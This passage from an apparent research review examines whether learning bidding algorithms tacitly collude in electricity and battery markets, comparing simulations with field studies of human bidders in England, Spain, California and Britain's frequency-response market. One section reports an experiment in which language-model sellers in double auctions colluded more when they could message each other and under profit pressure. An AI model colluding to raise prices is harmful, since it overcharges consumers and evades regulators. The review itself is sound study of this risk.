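Seredyński and Tsaousoglou first tested whether rivals punish a generator for departing from its learned strategy. After training, they took control of one generator and, in each auction, had it make the most profitable offer against its rivals' latest bids. The rivals kept using their learned strategies. A collusive response would be to cut their bids, reducing the deviator's profit, and later return to their old bids.

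The second test used programs trained again with a very low discount factor and very little memory. If high prices depend on threats, these programs should bid more competitively.

The third test replaces learning with iterated best response. Starting from the learned bids, each generator in turn switches to its most profitable offer against the others' current offers. Repeating this is a standard way to approximate a one-shot Nash equilibrium. The learned outcome looks collusive if the first generators to switch gain at first but end up earning less than they did under the learned strategies.

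| Market | Punishment of a deviator | Retraining without memory or foresight | Iterated best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | All three rivals cut their bids | No general fall in bids, but no punishment | Early gains, then mostly lower profits |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals cut their bids | No general fall in bids, but no punishment | Early gains, then lower profits for all |
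| Medium demand, large cost differences | None | Bids almost unchanged, still no punishment | No such pattern |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the outcomes in the two low-demand markets are consistent with tacit collusion, and they attribute the high price in the third market to market power created by the network. In the second market, G2 hardly reacted to the deviation. They suggest that G5 and G6 could punish the deviator without G2's help, so G2 avoided the cost of joining in.

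The third test is the most persuasive because it compares learned profits with an approximate Nash benchmark. However, it finds at most one equilibrium per starting point, and a uniform-price market can have several. In the example of two 60 MW stations, profits at a price of 100 exceed those in one equilibrium and equal those in another. Den Boer and colleagues' objection to forced price cuts applies to the punishment test, which made only one generator deviate in each market. A different generator might have been able to undercut without being punished.

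### High bids without memory

In the second test, without memory or foresight, some generators bid less and others bid more, so the expected general move towards competition did not occur. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou still count the test as evidence of collusion in the two low-demand markets, because punishment disappeared when they repeated the forced deviation. But programs with almost no record of earlier auctions can't respond to a deviation, so the punishment would have disappeared whether or not it had been keeping prices up.

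Removing memory made little consistent difference in this power market, whereas it eliminated nearly all of the extra profit in Calvano and colleagues' shop experiments. The programs in the low-demand markets learned to punish, but the evidence that punishment kept their prices high is weak. It may still have done so, because programs with and without memory could arrive at similar bids for different reasons.

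Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's explanation is that the network gave the generators market power that did not depend on memory. Kell, Forshaw and McGough's *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020) gives an idea of how much a learning bidder can raise prices through market power alone. They simulated the British market of 2018 with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants under uniform pricing. One company, or a group acting as one, learned its bids with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an earlier and simpler relative of TD3, while the others offered at marginal cost. Prices rose by about 25% once the learner controlled more than about 11% of capacity, and climbed steeply once it controlled more than about 35%. A price cap of roughly twice the average price removed most of the effect. The other companies could not learn to retaliate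 or cooperate, so the price increases caused by a single learning company can't be tacit collusion.

Market power does not fully explain the result in the third market that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested. When G5 deviated there, it kept the extra profit, and no rival punished it. If G5 had already been using its market power fully, it would have had no better offer to switch to. G5's program may have failed to find the better offer, or it may have been unable to make it, since the best-response calculation can price each block separately while the program can only choose a slope.

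Seredyński and Tsaousoglou argue that limiting each generator to one number can only make collusion harder to find, so a positive result should also hold for generators that price each block freely. But the limit also removes ways to undercut. A generator can't lower the price of one block by a cent to get ahead of a rival, and in the simplest theory the temptation to do so keeps prices from staying high.

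The programs were also not strictly independent, because their critics could use information about the whole market during training. Each generator still sought its own profit, so sharing this information was not an instruction to collude. Repeating the experiment with separate critics would show how much the shared information matters.

### Profits above every Nash equilibrium

Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan, who used a deep Q-network approach, call an outcome collusive if every firm earns more than it would in any Nash equilibrium of the one-shot market. This definition requires no forced deviation.

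How strict this definition is depends on the market. When the two 100 MW stations from the theory above each offer a single price to meet demand of 100 MW, neither earns anything in the one-shot equilibrium, so any price above cost at which they share the sales counts as collusive. If each station has 60 MW instead and pricing is uniform, the first earns 4,800 and the second 3,200 in one equilibrium at the price cap, and the roles are reversed in another. Both would have to earn more than 4,800 to meet the definition, but together they can earn at most 8,000. No outcome in that market could therefore count as collusive, even though buyers pay the highest price allowed.

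Collusion found under this definition is therefore hard to dismiss as ordinary market power, but prices may still be high when none is found. The definition also doesn't require a threat, so high profits caused by poor learning could qualify as collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou regard Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan's work as important evidence that generators can learn to bid above the competitive level.

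Simulations of this kind are older than the economics literature on pricing algorithms might suggest. *Agent-Based Analysis of Capacity Withholding and Tacit Collusion in Electricity Markets* (Tellidou and Bakirtzis, 2007) modelled hourly auctions with locational prices as a repeated game between generators that used reinforcement learning. *Analysis of Collusion and Competition in Electricity Markets Using an Agent-Based Approach* (Esmaeili Aliabadi, 2016), a thesis, cited several earlier simulations in which repeated bidding led to tacit collusion. It simulated Q-learners on small networks under a wide range of learning settings. The generators' behaviour depended on the pricing rule and on how the operator divided sales between tied offers, which most studies fix without comment.

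*Assessing long-term electricity market design for ambitious decarbonization targets* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liang and colleagues (2020) had generators learn separately with DDPG and found that their profits rose, moving away from the calculated equilibrium, as the discount factor increased. The theory of repeated games predicts this effect.

A higher discount factor also makes learning harder. At 0.99, a steady profit of 100 per auction has a long-run value of 10,000. An offer that adds 5 to the profit in one auction raises that value by only 0.05%, which a neural network can easily miss. At a discount factor of zero, the same offer raises the value by 5%. Patient programs could thus earn higher profits because of threats or because they failed to find more profitable offers. A forced deviation or a best-response check would help distinguish the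 two explanations.

### Batteries that learn to hold back

A battery earns money from the gap between low and high prices, and its own trading narrows that gap. Suppose the night price is 20 dollars plus one dollar for every megawatt-hour batteries buy, and the evening price is 100 dollars minus one dollar for every megawatt-hour they sell. Suppose also that storage loses no energy and costs nothing to run. The last column of the table shows how much of the possible saving in generation costs is lost, assuming other sellers offer at marginal cost.

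| Battery owners | Energy traded (MWh) | Night and evening price ($) | Joint profit ($) | Saving forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small owners | 40 | 60 and 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Four, one-shot Nash | 32 | 52 and 68 | 512 | 4% |
| Two, one-shot Nash | 26.7 | 46.7 and 73.3 | 711 | 11% |
| Two, colluding | 20 | 40 and 80 | 800 | 25% |
| One | 20 | 40 and 80 | 800 | 25% |

Two colluding owners each trade 10 MWh and earn 400. Either could earn 450 by trading 15 MWh instead, so they face the same temptation as generators that keep prices high.

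*Battery Operations in Electricity Markets* (2024) reports a similar pattern in models calibrated to two real markets with a day-ahead and a real-time stage. One strategic battery causes a moderate loss of efficiency, and even limited competition removes most of that loss. But the benefit of a second owner disappears if the two owners learn to behave like one.

*Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) simulates a few operators that use Q-learning to buy and sell stored electricity. In an early version, *Algorithms in Power Markets*, each operator runs a fleet of batteries for many households. Each program learns on its own, using past market prices and its own payoffs. The programs receive no description of the market and are not told that they have competitors. They soon make decisions that look collusive, with profits above the competitive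 level and lower benefits for society as a whole.

In the early version of their paper, Abada and Lambin describe programs that systematically collude, but in the published article they call the outcomes "seemingly collusive" and argue that imperfect exploration could produce them without any sophisticated strategy.

Storage probably makes exploration harder. Buying an extra megawatt-hour at night causes an immediate loss, and the program learns that the purchase was worthwhile only if it later sells the energy at a good price. In the example, an owner that trades 10 MWh has to buy 5 more and sell them in the evening before it earns any of the 50 dollars from cheating. A program that stops exploring too soon may never learn this and so keep trading the collusive amount, even without a threat of punishment.

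The best evidence for this explanation comes from a simpler market without batteries. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) first analysed two Q-learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. The programs do not settle on cooperation if they explore at a constant rate forever, but they keep cooperating if exploration fades too quickly after they have come to overvalue cooperation. The paper then simulated sellers that chose quantities and could remember the last price. Programs that still explored 10% of the time at the end of training cooperated less than those that explored 1% or 0.1% of the time.

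More sophisticated learners, including an actor-critic program, did not cooperate in that market. The actor-critic program also consistently earned more than Q-learning when the two competed, as Exp3 did in den Boer and colleagues' experiments. Abada and colleagues therefore suggest that choosing an overly simple program could be a sign of collusion. Poor exploration does not explain every case of cooperation, however, since *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes a route to cooperation that persists while exploration continues.

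### Interventions in the battery market

If high prices come from learning mistakes, a regulator might be able to correct them. Abada and Lambin first added another player to the market, possibly run by a regulator, that aimed to maximise social welfare or reduce excess profits, but it did little to restrain the other programs. In a Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*, Zhang (2023) confirmed this in Abada and Lambin's model and in a simpler one.

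One possible reason is that private owners trade less when a public battery trades more. If a public battery that can trade 10 MWh joins the two competing owners in the example above, the private owners cut their combined trade from 26.7 to 20 MWh in the new equilibrium. Total trade rises only to 30 MWh, so two-thirds of the public battery's effect is lost. A public battery large enough to trade the full 40 MWh would solve the problem, but it would leave no trade for the private batteries.

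Two other interventions worked. One was to have the regulator's player act while the programs were still learning, so that they did not learn to collude. This fits the poor-exploration explanation, because a program that has stopped exploring is unlikely to detect that the market has changed. Such timing would be difficult to arrange in practice, because real bidding programs enter the market at different times, their owners retrain them, and much of the learning may take place in private simulators that a regulator can't access.

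The other remedy was decentralised learning, in which each small battery or generator has its own independent algorithm. Part of the benefit would come from having more competitors, as in the table. Abada and Lambin acknowledge that economic theory would predict this result, but thought it needed checking because interacting algorithms can behave in unexpected ways. The remedy conflicts with current practice in the NEM, where many batteries share a software supplier. Separate ownership would not be enough if the owners still shared a learning program.

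Zhang also tried limits on battery and output capacity, but these did not improve welfare as hoped. Taxes and a scheme of rewards and punishments did better. Both of these remedies require the regulator to know what competitive behaviour would look like, which is easier in a simulation than in a market where the value of stored energy depends on private forecasts. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (2026) presents a newer framework that models large storage operators as players in a repeated game, with a detailed market-clearing process and uncertain conditions. This framework could help test such remedies under more realistic assumptions.

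### Simulations in which learners compete

Other learning generators have reached competitive or one-shot Nash outcomes. *Modeling of Collusion Behavior in the Electrical Market* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) simulated two generators on a three-bus network, with costs of 17.50 and 20 dollars per MWh. The generators used DDPG, and each treated the other as part of its environment. They settled on offers of 22.59 and 24.83, close to the Nash offers of 22.70 and 24.65 found by a separate optimisation method. Offers rose to 28.81 and 29.14 only when the generators were rewarded for joint profit.

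Liu and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the threat of later punishment could not have influenced either program. Their result shows that independent learners that ignore future rewards can reach a Nash equilibrium on a congested network, but learners that take them into account might behave differently.

Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues review several other competitive results. In one simulation, deep-learning generators reached a Nash equilibrium when transmission lines were not congested, which fits Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's finding that markups were modest without line limits. In another, generators whose critics shared information during training reached a Nash equilibrium in a day-ahead market. In a third, independent learners reached a Bertrand equilibrium, in which price competition keeps sellers from charging more, but only after the researchers searched extensively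 for suitable learning settings.

Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues (2024), in *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation*, examined why independent learners often miss the equilibrium. They attribute this to non-stationarity, meaning that what an offer earns keeps changing while rivals are also learning.

They measured each program's prediction error, which is the gap between the profit it expected and the profit it earned. They also measured how much more it could have earned with a different offer if its rivals' strategies stayed the same. They call this the optimality deficit, and it is zero for every firm in a Nash equilibrium. With a single Q-learner alone in the market, both measures fell close to zero. With three Q-learners and no hidden information about costs or capacity, the prediction error again fell close to zero but the optimality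 deficit did not, so the programs could predict their own profits accurately and still miss a better offer.

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues found the same problem with deep learning. When two DDPG programs competed on price alone, they failed to reach the equilibrium, although a single DDPG program did well as a monopolist and against a rival that always offered at cost. Programs with a joint critic, which takes both firms' offers as input, came much closer. In a market where firms chose prices and quantities, the independent programs earned more than those with joint critics. Someone who looked only at the independent programs' profits would therefore overestimate how much the market design rewards strategic bidding.

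They also prove that a joint critic's profit estimates become correct if every relevant combination of offers keeps occurring. They overstate this result by describing it as a guarantee that the firms will reach a Nash equilibrium. Two 60 MW stations under pay-as-bid pricing, for example, have no stable pair of fixed offers, however accurately each predicts its profit.

Joint critics lowered profits in Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues' market, so sharing information during training may not have caused the high prices in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's seven-bus network. Strictly independent programs might even have charged more, though as much because of learning errors as because of threats.

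Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues treat outcomes away from a Nash equilibrium as failures of the simulation. That makes sense if the programs stand in for rational human managers, who would presumably notice a better offer, but less sense if the question is what bidding software will do. When real generators use programs that miss the equilibrium in the same way, customers still pay the resulting price.

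### Tuning until the market is competitive

Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues' own model shows how the choice of learning settings can decide in advance whether the outcome is competitive. They simulate companies choosing which plants to build in a simplified Italian power system under different support schemes and carbon policies. The companies learn separately with PPO, the policy method that Deng and colleagues tested in shops. Because independent learning can go wrong, Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues searched extensively over learning settings to ensure outcomes "consistent with competitive behavior".

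Searching for learning settings that lead to competitive outcomes is reasonable when comparing energy policies, since a quirk of the learning method could otherwise hide the effect of a carbon tax. But the result can't count as evidence that independent learners compete, because the search discards settings that lead to uncompetitive outcomes, and those settings are the ones that would answer the question about collusion.

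Selection can also work in the other direction. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou started with a network where collusion was possible and tested only the markets that looked most suspicious. This approach, which they disclose, is a sensible way to find out whether collusion can happen at all. But because of it, their two positive cases among 18 markets (11%) should not be read as an estimate of how often learning bidders collude.

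A more useful experiment would choose settings the way a power company would, by their effect on its own profit. Even then, the result would depend on which rivals the company used for testing. In the example of two 100 MW stations, suppose copies of program X share the market at the cap and earn 4,000 an hour each, while copies of program Y undercut each other until they earn nothing. A company that tests each program against a copy of itself will choose X, but one that tests them against a rival whose offer stays at the cap may choose Y, because a program that undercuts to 99 earns 7,900 an hour.

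A firm that tests against recordings of its rivals' past bids is closer to the second developer, while a supplier that serves several competing generators and trains its product in a simulator full of copies of it is closer to the first. Such a supplier could select a collusive program without looking for collusion, by keeping the version with the best average results for its customers.

Researchers could reduce the problem by reporting results for a range of settings, as Calvano and colleagues did. Computing time need not prevent this in small markets. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues ran their main bidding experiments in under an hour on a personal laptop.

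### Language models as bidders

Simulated power markets still seem to rely on learners built for the task, and experiments with language models bidding as power generators are hard to find. The closest evidence is *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), in which five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded metals over 30 rounds. Both sides posted offers, whereas only sellers do in the power auctions above.

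The sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages in ordinary language. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, while pressure to make more profit led to earlier and stronger collusion. Mixing different models in a group did not always make it less prone to collude. If that holds in power markets, requiring generators to use different models would be an unreliable safeguard, even though mixing algorithms often brought down high prices among simpler learners.

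The experiment found less collusion without communication, and those results are more relevant here because independent bidders in a power auction can't exchange messages. Language models might still find ways to signal through their bids. Testing this would require letting them set full bid stacks over many auctions.

### The main simulations compared

| Study | Algorithm | Market | Benchmark | Independent training | Result |
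|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seredyński and Tsaousoglou | TD3 | Four generators, seven-bus network | Marginal cost, then iterated best response | No, critics used joint information | Two of three tested markets consistent with collusion |
| Liang and colleagues | DDPG | Generators with rising costs | Calculated equilibrium | Yes | Profits rose with the discount factor |
| Abada and Lambin | Q-learning | Competing battery operators | Competitive profit and welfare | Yes | Seemingly collusive, possibly from poor exploration |
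| Liu and colleagues | DDPG | Two generators, three-bus network | Nash equilibrium | Yes | Close to Nash with a discount factor of zero |
| Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues | Q-learning, DDPG and a version with joint critics | Small day-ahead markets | Best reply to rivals | Both kinds | Independent learners missed the equilibrium; joint critics came closer |
| Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues | PPO | Investment in a simplified Italian system | Competitive behaviour | Yes | Competitive after a search over settings |
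| Kell and colleagues | DDPG | British market of 2018 | Marginal-cost bidding | Only one learner | Prices up about 25% once it held over 11% of capacity |

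## Field studies of power auctions with human bidders

Researchers can't reset a power company, force it to change an offer or look up its every cost, as they could with the learners in those simulations. They have to estimate its costs from outside and work out what it would have earned by bidding differently. Several researchers have done so for auctions between the mid-1990s and 2011, when people decided the bids, and their results are the baseline for any claim about bidding software.

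### England and Wales, 1995 to 2000

In the late 1990s, ownership of power stations in England and Wales was becoming less concentrated, so one-shot models implied that market power should decline. Sweeting (2007), in *Market Power in the England and Wales Wholesale Electricity Market 1995-2000*, found that generators still exercised a great deal of it. Sweeting tested whether each generator was acting alone by checking whether its bids maximized its short-run profit given the others' bids. From the beginning of 1997, the two largest generators could have earned more by producing more.

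A firm that relies on its own market power holds back output only until holding back more would no longer raise its profit. If it holds back more than that, it gives up current profit and needs some reason to do so. Sweeting concludes that the behaviour was consistent with tacit collusion. Calvano and colleagues applied much the same test to their pricing programs.

That is a real attempt to separate collusion from unilateral market power, but the same result could have other causes. A generator might hold back output this year to get better forward contracts next year, whatever its rival does. The generators may also have bid badly.

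### Price wars in Spain, 1998

Spain's daily electricity auction, new in 1998, used uniform pricing, and two firms, Endesa and Iberdrola, controlled almost 80% of generating capacity. Prices mostly followed demand and costs, but several times that year they fell steeply for days and then recovered, with no matching change in costs. Fabra and Toro (2005), in *Price wars and collusion in the Spanish electricity market*, fitted a statistical model in which the average price could switch between two levels, after allowing for the two firms' costs and output. The estimated levels were about 27 and 19 euros per MWh. Fabra and Toro interpret the low level as price wars and date five of them.

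| Dates in 1998 | Days | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May to 13 May | 10 | 44% |
| 14 June to 3 July | 20 | 41% |
| 8 to 12 September | 5 | 19% |
| 19 to 26 October | 8 | 34% |
| 20 to 30 December | 11 | 22% |

Low prices on some days could also come from a one-shot equilibrium in which sellers randomise their bids, though Fabra and Toro answer that prices would then not stay low for so long. Their best argument for collusion is based on the compensation that generators received under the Spanish reform for investments made under the old regime. The total compensation shrank as the auction price rose. Endesa's share of the compensation was 51.2% and it produced about 46% of the electricity, while Iberdrola's share was 27.1% and it produced about 31%.

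For every 100 MWh sold in the market, a one-euro price rise earned Endesa 46 euros in sales and cost it about 51 in compensation. Iberdrola gained 31 and lost 27. Acting alone, Endesa should have wanted a low price, even one below its marginal cost. Its average mark-up was −12% during the price wars and 18% in the high-price periods. The 18% mark-up is hard to explain by Endesa's own market power, because the company lost money when the price rose.

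The size of that mark-up isn't certain enough to support the argument. The article's summary statistics put Endesa's average mark-up for the whole year at about −1%, which doesn't fit with 18% on the roughly 300 days outside the price wars. The argument also assumes that Endesa expected to receive the compensation in full. Fabra and Toro think that expectation was reasonable in 1998, because doubts arose only in 1999, when the European Commission began to investigate the payments as possible state aid.

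Fabra and Toro then looked at what happened just before each price war. If the firms had an understanding, Endesa would have cheated on it in the usual way, by producing more. Iberdrola would have cheated by producing less, because it gained from a higher price while Endesa bore the loss. Either kind of cheating would have raised Endesa's market share and lowered Iberdrola's, and wars did tend to start after such shifts. They estimate that a 10% jump in Endesa's share raised the chance of a war starting the next day from under 3% to about 9%. Wars also became more likely after the price had risen, the reverse of the textbook pattern, which suggests that Iberdrola was the firm suspected of cheating.

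This part of the evidence is thin. There were only five price wars, and of the six warning signs that Fabra and Toro tested, none had an estimated effect on the start of a war larger than 1.2 times its standard error. The data do reject a model in which the chance of switching between price levels never changes, but that is a weaker finding. Fabra and Toro are cautious about applying Green and Porter's theory of price wars because they doubt that firms in such a new market would be that sophisticated.

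### California, 1998 to 2000

Wholesale power in California cost 31 dollars per MWh on average from 1998 to May 2000, and 141 dollars in the summer and autumn of 2000, shortly before the market collapsed. If collusion were easy among five firms, it should have appeared in this market. Five generators of similar size came to own nearly all of the state's fossil-fuelled capacity and bid every day in a uniform-price auction. They had good estimates of each other's costs from public records, and until October 2000 a public website showed the output of almost every plant in real time.

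Puller (2007), in *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market*, found that all five firms exercised market power. In at least 87% of the early-evening hours studied, each firm had unused capacity, and the market price was on average 20 to 61 dollars above the cost of using that capacity. To find out what kind of market power this was, Puller calculated three prices for the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. each day.

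| Assumed behaviour of the five firms | Actual price compared with the calculated price ($/MWh) |
|---|---|
| Each offers at marginal cost | 16.22 higher |
| Each chooses its own best output (Cournot) | 3.28 higher |
| All maximise joint profit | 52.03 lower |

In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce while taking its rivals' output as given, so the outcome is a one-shot Nash equilibrium. The gap of 3.28 is small enough to be chance. Two firms colluding while three competed could have produced the same average, so Puller also estimated each firm's behaviour separately, and found no colluding group. Most of the sharp rise in prices in 2000 came from higher costs and from demand conditions that gave each firm more power over the price. From June to August 2000, prices exceeded the Cournot level by more than chance would explain, but they stayed far below the full-collusion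 level.

How strongly this suggests that the firms did not collude depends on the benchmark. As Puller notes, Cournot gives the highest price that one-shot competition in supply curves can support. Suppose a firm sells 2,000 MW, and small outside suppliers offer 50 MW more for every dollar the price rises. Under Cournot, only those suppliers respond to a higher price, so the firm's best markup is 2,000/50, or 40 dollars. If its four large rivals also each offered 50 MW more per dollar, its best markup would be 8 dollars. A price at the Cournot level rules out anything near full collusion, but it could still be well above the price in a more competitive one-shot equilibrium. Puller had data on output but not on bids, so he could not fit a supply-curve model.

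*Changing Conduct with Changing Demand*, a paper from the consultancy Brattle Group, argues that Californian suppliers did coordinate in 2000. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because collusion makes the least difference when demand is close to capacity, and Puller studied a single hour chosen for its sustained high demand.

### Learning to bid for frequency response, 2005 to 2011

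The English, Spanish and Californian studies contain little about how firms came to bid as they did. Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes followed the British market for frequency response from its first day. In this reserve service, a power station lets the grid operator adjust its output from second to second. Power stations had to provide it at a fixed price of about £1.70 per MWh until November 2005, when the regulator let them name their own price. The grid operator, National Grid, had objected that firms would exploit its obligation to buy the service, and the price doubled within a year.

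Each generating unit submitted one bid a month, and National Grid paid the units it used what they had bid. It didn't always choose the cheapest, because some units were more precise or better placed. It published all the bids, so the 29 firms in the market could see what their rivals had bid. At first, though, they didn't know how their rivals would bid or how much National Grid would care about price. *Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) divides what followed into three phases.

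| Period | Average price (£/MWh) | Units that changed their bid in a typical month |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2005 to Feb 2007 | Rose from 3.1 to 7.2 | 4 in 10, by £1 to £3 |
| Mar 2007 to May 2009 | Fell to 4.8 | 3 in 10, by about £1 |
| June 2009 to Oct 2011 | Between 4.3 and 5.1 | 3 in 10, by about £0.50 |

In the first phase some firms experimented, some copied others, and some did nothing for months. A manager at Drax, the largest seller, recalled that "to some extent it was guess work, follow the price of others". Drax hired a trader for this market in 2006, and its revenue from frequency response more than tripled within a year. Drax's rising bids drove the price to its peak. Then two rivals, Seabank and Barking, cut their bids sharply and took much of its business, and Drax followed them down. At the end of 2007 Drax raised its bid for exactly two months, long enough for others to see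 it and follow. This may have been an invitation to keep prices high together, but nobody followed, and Drax lowered its bid again.

Doraszelski and colleagues tested how well different models of learning predicted bids in the second and third phases. They excluded the first phase because modelling it would have required a theory of experimentation. Their models combine two ideas. In fictitious play, a firm expects its rivals to bid as they have in the past, possibly giving recent months more weight. In adaptive learning, it uses all the data so far to re-estimate each month how sensitive National Grid is to price. The firm then makes the bid it expects to earn the most next month, without considering how rivals might react later. The table shows the average error in predicting the market price one month ahead.

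| Model | Error, second phase (£/MWh) | Error, third phase (£/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals repeat last month's bids; firm learns price sensitivity | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| All past bids count equally; firm learns price sensitivity | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Nash equilibrium; firms know demand | 0.53 | 0.17 |

While prices were falling, models in which firms react to recent bids described the market much better than the equilibrium model did. The simplest learning model was nearly as accurate when it predicted the whole second phase from its own earlier predictions, with an average error of 0.31. By the third phase, the learning and equilibrium models made almost the same predictions.

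Prices settled close to a one-shot Nash equilibrium, but far above marginal cost. Doraszelski and colleagues estimate that the service cost £1.40 per MWh on average, less than a third of the final price. One-shot competition can explain such a margin. They estimate that raising a unit's bid by 1% reduced its sales by only about 1.6%. A small seller in that position maximizes its profit by charging about 2.6 times its cost, and firms with many units do best by charging more.

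However, Doraszelski and colleagues could not observe costs, so they inferred them from the bids in the third phase by assuming that each firm was then maximising its own profit. That assumption excludes collusion and, as they acknowledge, makes the good fit with Nash equilibrium in the same phase less surprising. They therefore looked for collusion in other ways. Firms did not generally change their bids at the same time or in the same direction. When they assumed particular collusive arrangements, they could explain the bids only if the service had a negative cost. They also calculated that costs would have to be negative if firms had put more than a little weight on their rivals' profits. The old fixed price of £1.70, which was meant to reflect costs, also supports their cost estimate. Mild collusion, or collusion within a small group, remains possible, but anything close to a full cartel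 looks very unlikely.

The same data also give reason for caution about Sweeting's kind of test, because firms can miss profits without colluding. The ten largest firms' bids were typically 8% to 24% away from the bids that would, in hindsight, have earned the most, though this cost them only 0.5% to 8.2% of their profits. In Texas, according to Doraszelski and colleagues, Hortaçsu and Puller found that small sellers' bids were far from optimal between 2001 and 2003, while firms with large stakes came close. Missed profits are therefore better evidence of collusion when the firm is large and its losses are large and last for years. Sweeting's two generators were large and missed profits for years, so they meet at least two of these three conditions.

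### Pay-as-bid and published offers

The frequency-response market paid each firm the price it bid and published all the bids, yet prices fell. This is weak evidence against the AEMC's view that pay-as-bid encourages collusion, and against the fear that publishing bids always helps firms collude. But firms bid monthly, so one that undercut its rivals could keep its gains for weeks before they responded, and the products were not identical.

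Results may have differed in other markets. *Screening for Collusion in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, a literature review, cites work by Heim and Götz (2021) on whether pay-as-bid favoured collusion in Germany's market for reserve power. It also cites Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), who studied information and transparency in Alberta, Canada, where published offers may have helped firms recognise and follow one another. High prices alone would not show that pay-as-bid or published offers were responsible. In Germany, one would have to know what the same firms would have done under uniform pricing. The Alberta case would require evidence that firms responded to each other's offers and not just to the same weather and plant failures.

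### Withheld capacity in Italy

A dispute in Italy shows how hard it is to prove even unilateral market power. In a fact-finding inquiry, the energy regulator, ARERA, raised the possibility that generators had withheld capacity in 2023 and 2024. By November 2026, suspicion that hydropower producers were offering power at excessive prices had led the government to propose, in the draft budget law, regulating the price of at least half of their output for twenty years. Cambini and Lo Schiavo (2026) object in *Nel mercato elettrico non confondiamo rendite e manipolazioni* that the proposal confuses market manipulation with the profits that come from holding a hydropower concession.

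They illustrate withholding with invented numbers. Demand is 100 MWh, and four plants make these offers:

| Plant | Quantity (MWh) | Offer (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 |
| 2 | 30 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 130 |
| 4 | 30 | 180 |

The price is 130. Suppose one company owns plants 1 and 2 and raises its offer for plant 2 to 200. Plant 4 then replaces plant 2, and the price rises to 180. The company earns 2,500 euros more on plant 1 and loses 900 euros on plant 2, a net gain of 1,600 euros, while consumers pay 5,000 euros more.

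If the original offers equal the plants' costs, 1,900 of the other 3,400 euros covers the extra cost of producing the power, because more expensive plants have replaced a cheaper one. The remaining 1,500 euros goes to the owner of plant 3, who has done nothing. An investigator who saw only profits could mistake this for collusion, because both firms gained from the high price.

The investigator also has to know that plant 2's cost is 100, which is feasible for a gas plant. If plant 2 is a reservoir, its cost depends, like a battery's, on the price its owner expects later. Cambini and Lo Schiavo explain that a high offer is not illegal in itself under EU rules, but becomes manipulation if the company can't give a legitimate economic justification for it. Proving that a forecast was unreasonable is difficult, and even a successful case would show only what one company did, not whether its rivals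 had held back expecting it to do the same.

### From people to programs

In England and Spain, researchers suspect two large firms of tacit collusion. California's five generators and the 29 firms in frequency response came much closer to one-shot competition. Four markets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matches Potters and Suetens's survey of laboratory experiments, in which larger groups of people colluded less. Adding sellers reduced collusion less among Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners than among people, so a market with five or more similar sellers would be the most informative place to look for an effect of software. If two dominant generators use bidding programs and keep prices high, the programs may not be the cause, since two dominant generators with human bidders also kept prices high in the 1990s.

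Human bidders also needed far fewer rounds than Calvano and colleagues' programs. The frequency-response market settled after 43 monthly auctions. Australia's NEM runs that many in under four hours, but even at that pace the programs would have needed years. The firms began with an advantage, since they knew their own costs and had supplied the service for years. The rule that best describes their bidding, forecasting rivals' bids from recent behaviour and then making the most profitable bid, is close to what the AEMC says the Mosaic autobidder does. This is mildly reassuring about software of that type, but it is not evidence about programs that learn how rivals respond to their own bids.

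Prices in the frequency-response market more than doubled in 16 months, but two years later much of the increase had gone. A researcher who had stopped watching at 16 months might well have reported a drift towards collusion. Comparing prices just before and just after firms adopt bidding software carries the same risk, especially if the programs are still experimenting.

People may also have held back from raising prices for reasons that don't apply to a program. Puller mentions that regulators in California could have stepped in, changed the price cap and ordered refunds. Fear of this, rather than competition, may explain some of the 52 dollar gap between actual prices and the fully collusive level. A program trained only on auction profits doesn't account for this risk unless its owner builds it in. We also can't tell from prices and output whether the bidders ever spoke to each other.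 If the generators in England or Spain did, those markets would be weak evidence of what programs that can't communicate would learn to do.

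## Field studies of deployed bidding and pricing software

The British traders who sold frequency response submitted one bid a month for each generating unit. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's annual *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026), the average unit in Australia's NEM submitted about 189,000 bids in 2025, or one every three minutes, up from 23,000 in 2020. Most of the bids are for reserve services, and batteries account for most of the growth. Battery owners use autobidders because no team of traders could bid that often.

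### From forecast to bid stack

An autobidder uses measurements of the battery, especially how much energy it holds, and public data on prices, demand and the network. The owner supplies settings, such as how far the battery may run down, how much wear its warranty allows, which contracts it has to cover and how much risk to take. The software then forecasts prices, plans when to charge, discharge or stand in reserve, and turns the plan into a bid stack that complies with the market's rules.

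A battery has ten price bands for discharging and another ten for charging. After 12:30 p.m. the day before, the software can only move megawatts between bands. Suppose a 100 MW battery has 80 MW in a band at $120 and 20 MW in a band at $15,000. (All amounts from the NEM are in Australian dollars.) At 5:40 p.m., the forecast price for 7 p.m. rises from $150 to $400. The software may then move 60 MW into the top band to save the charge for 7 p.m., and move them back ten minutes later if the forecast falls. Each rebid must include a brief, verifiable reason and the time of the event that prompted it.

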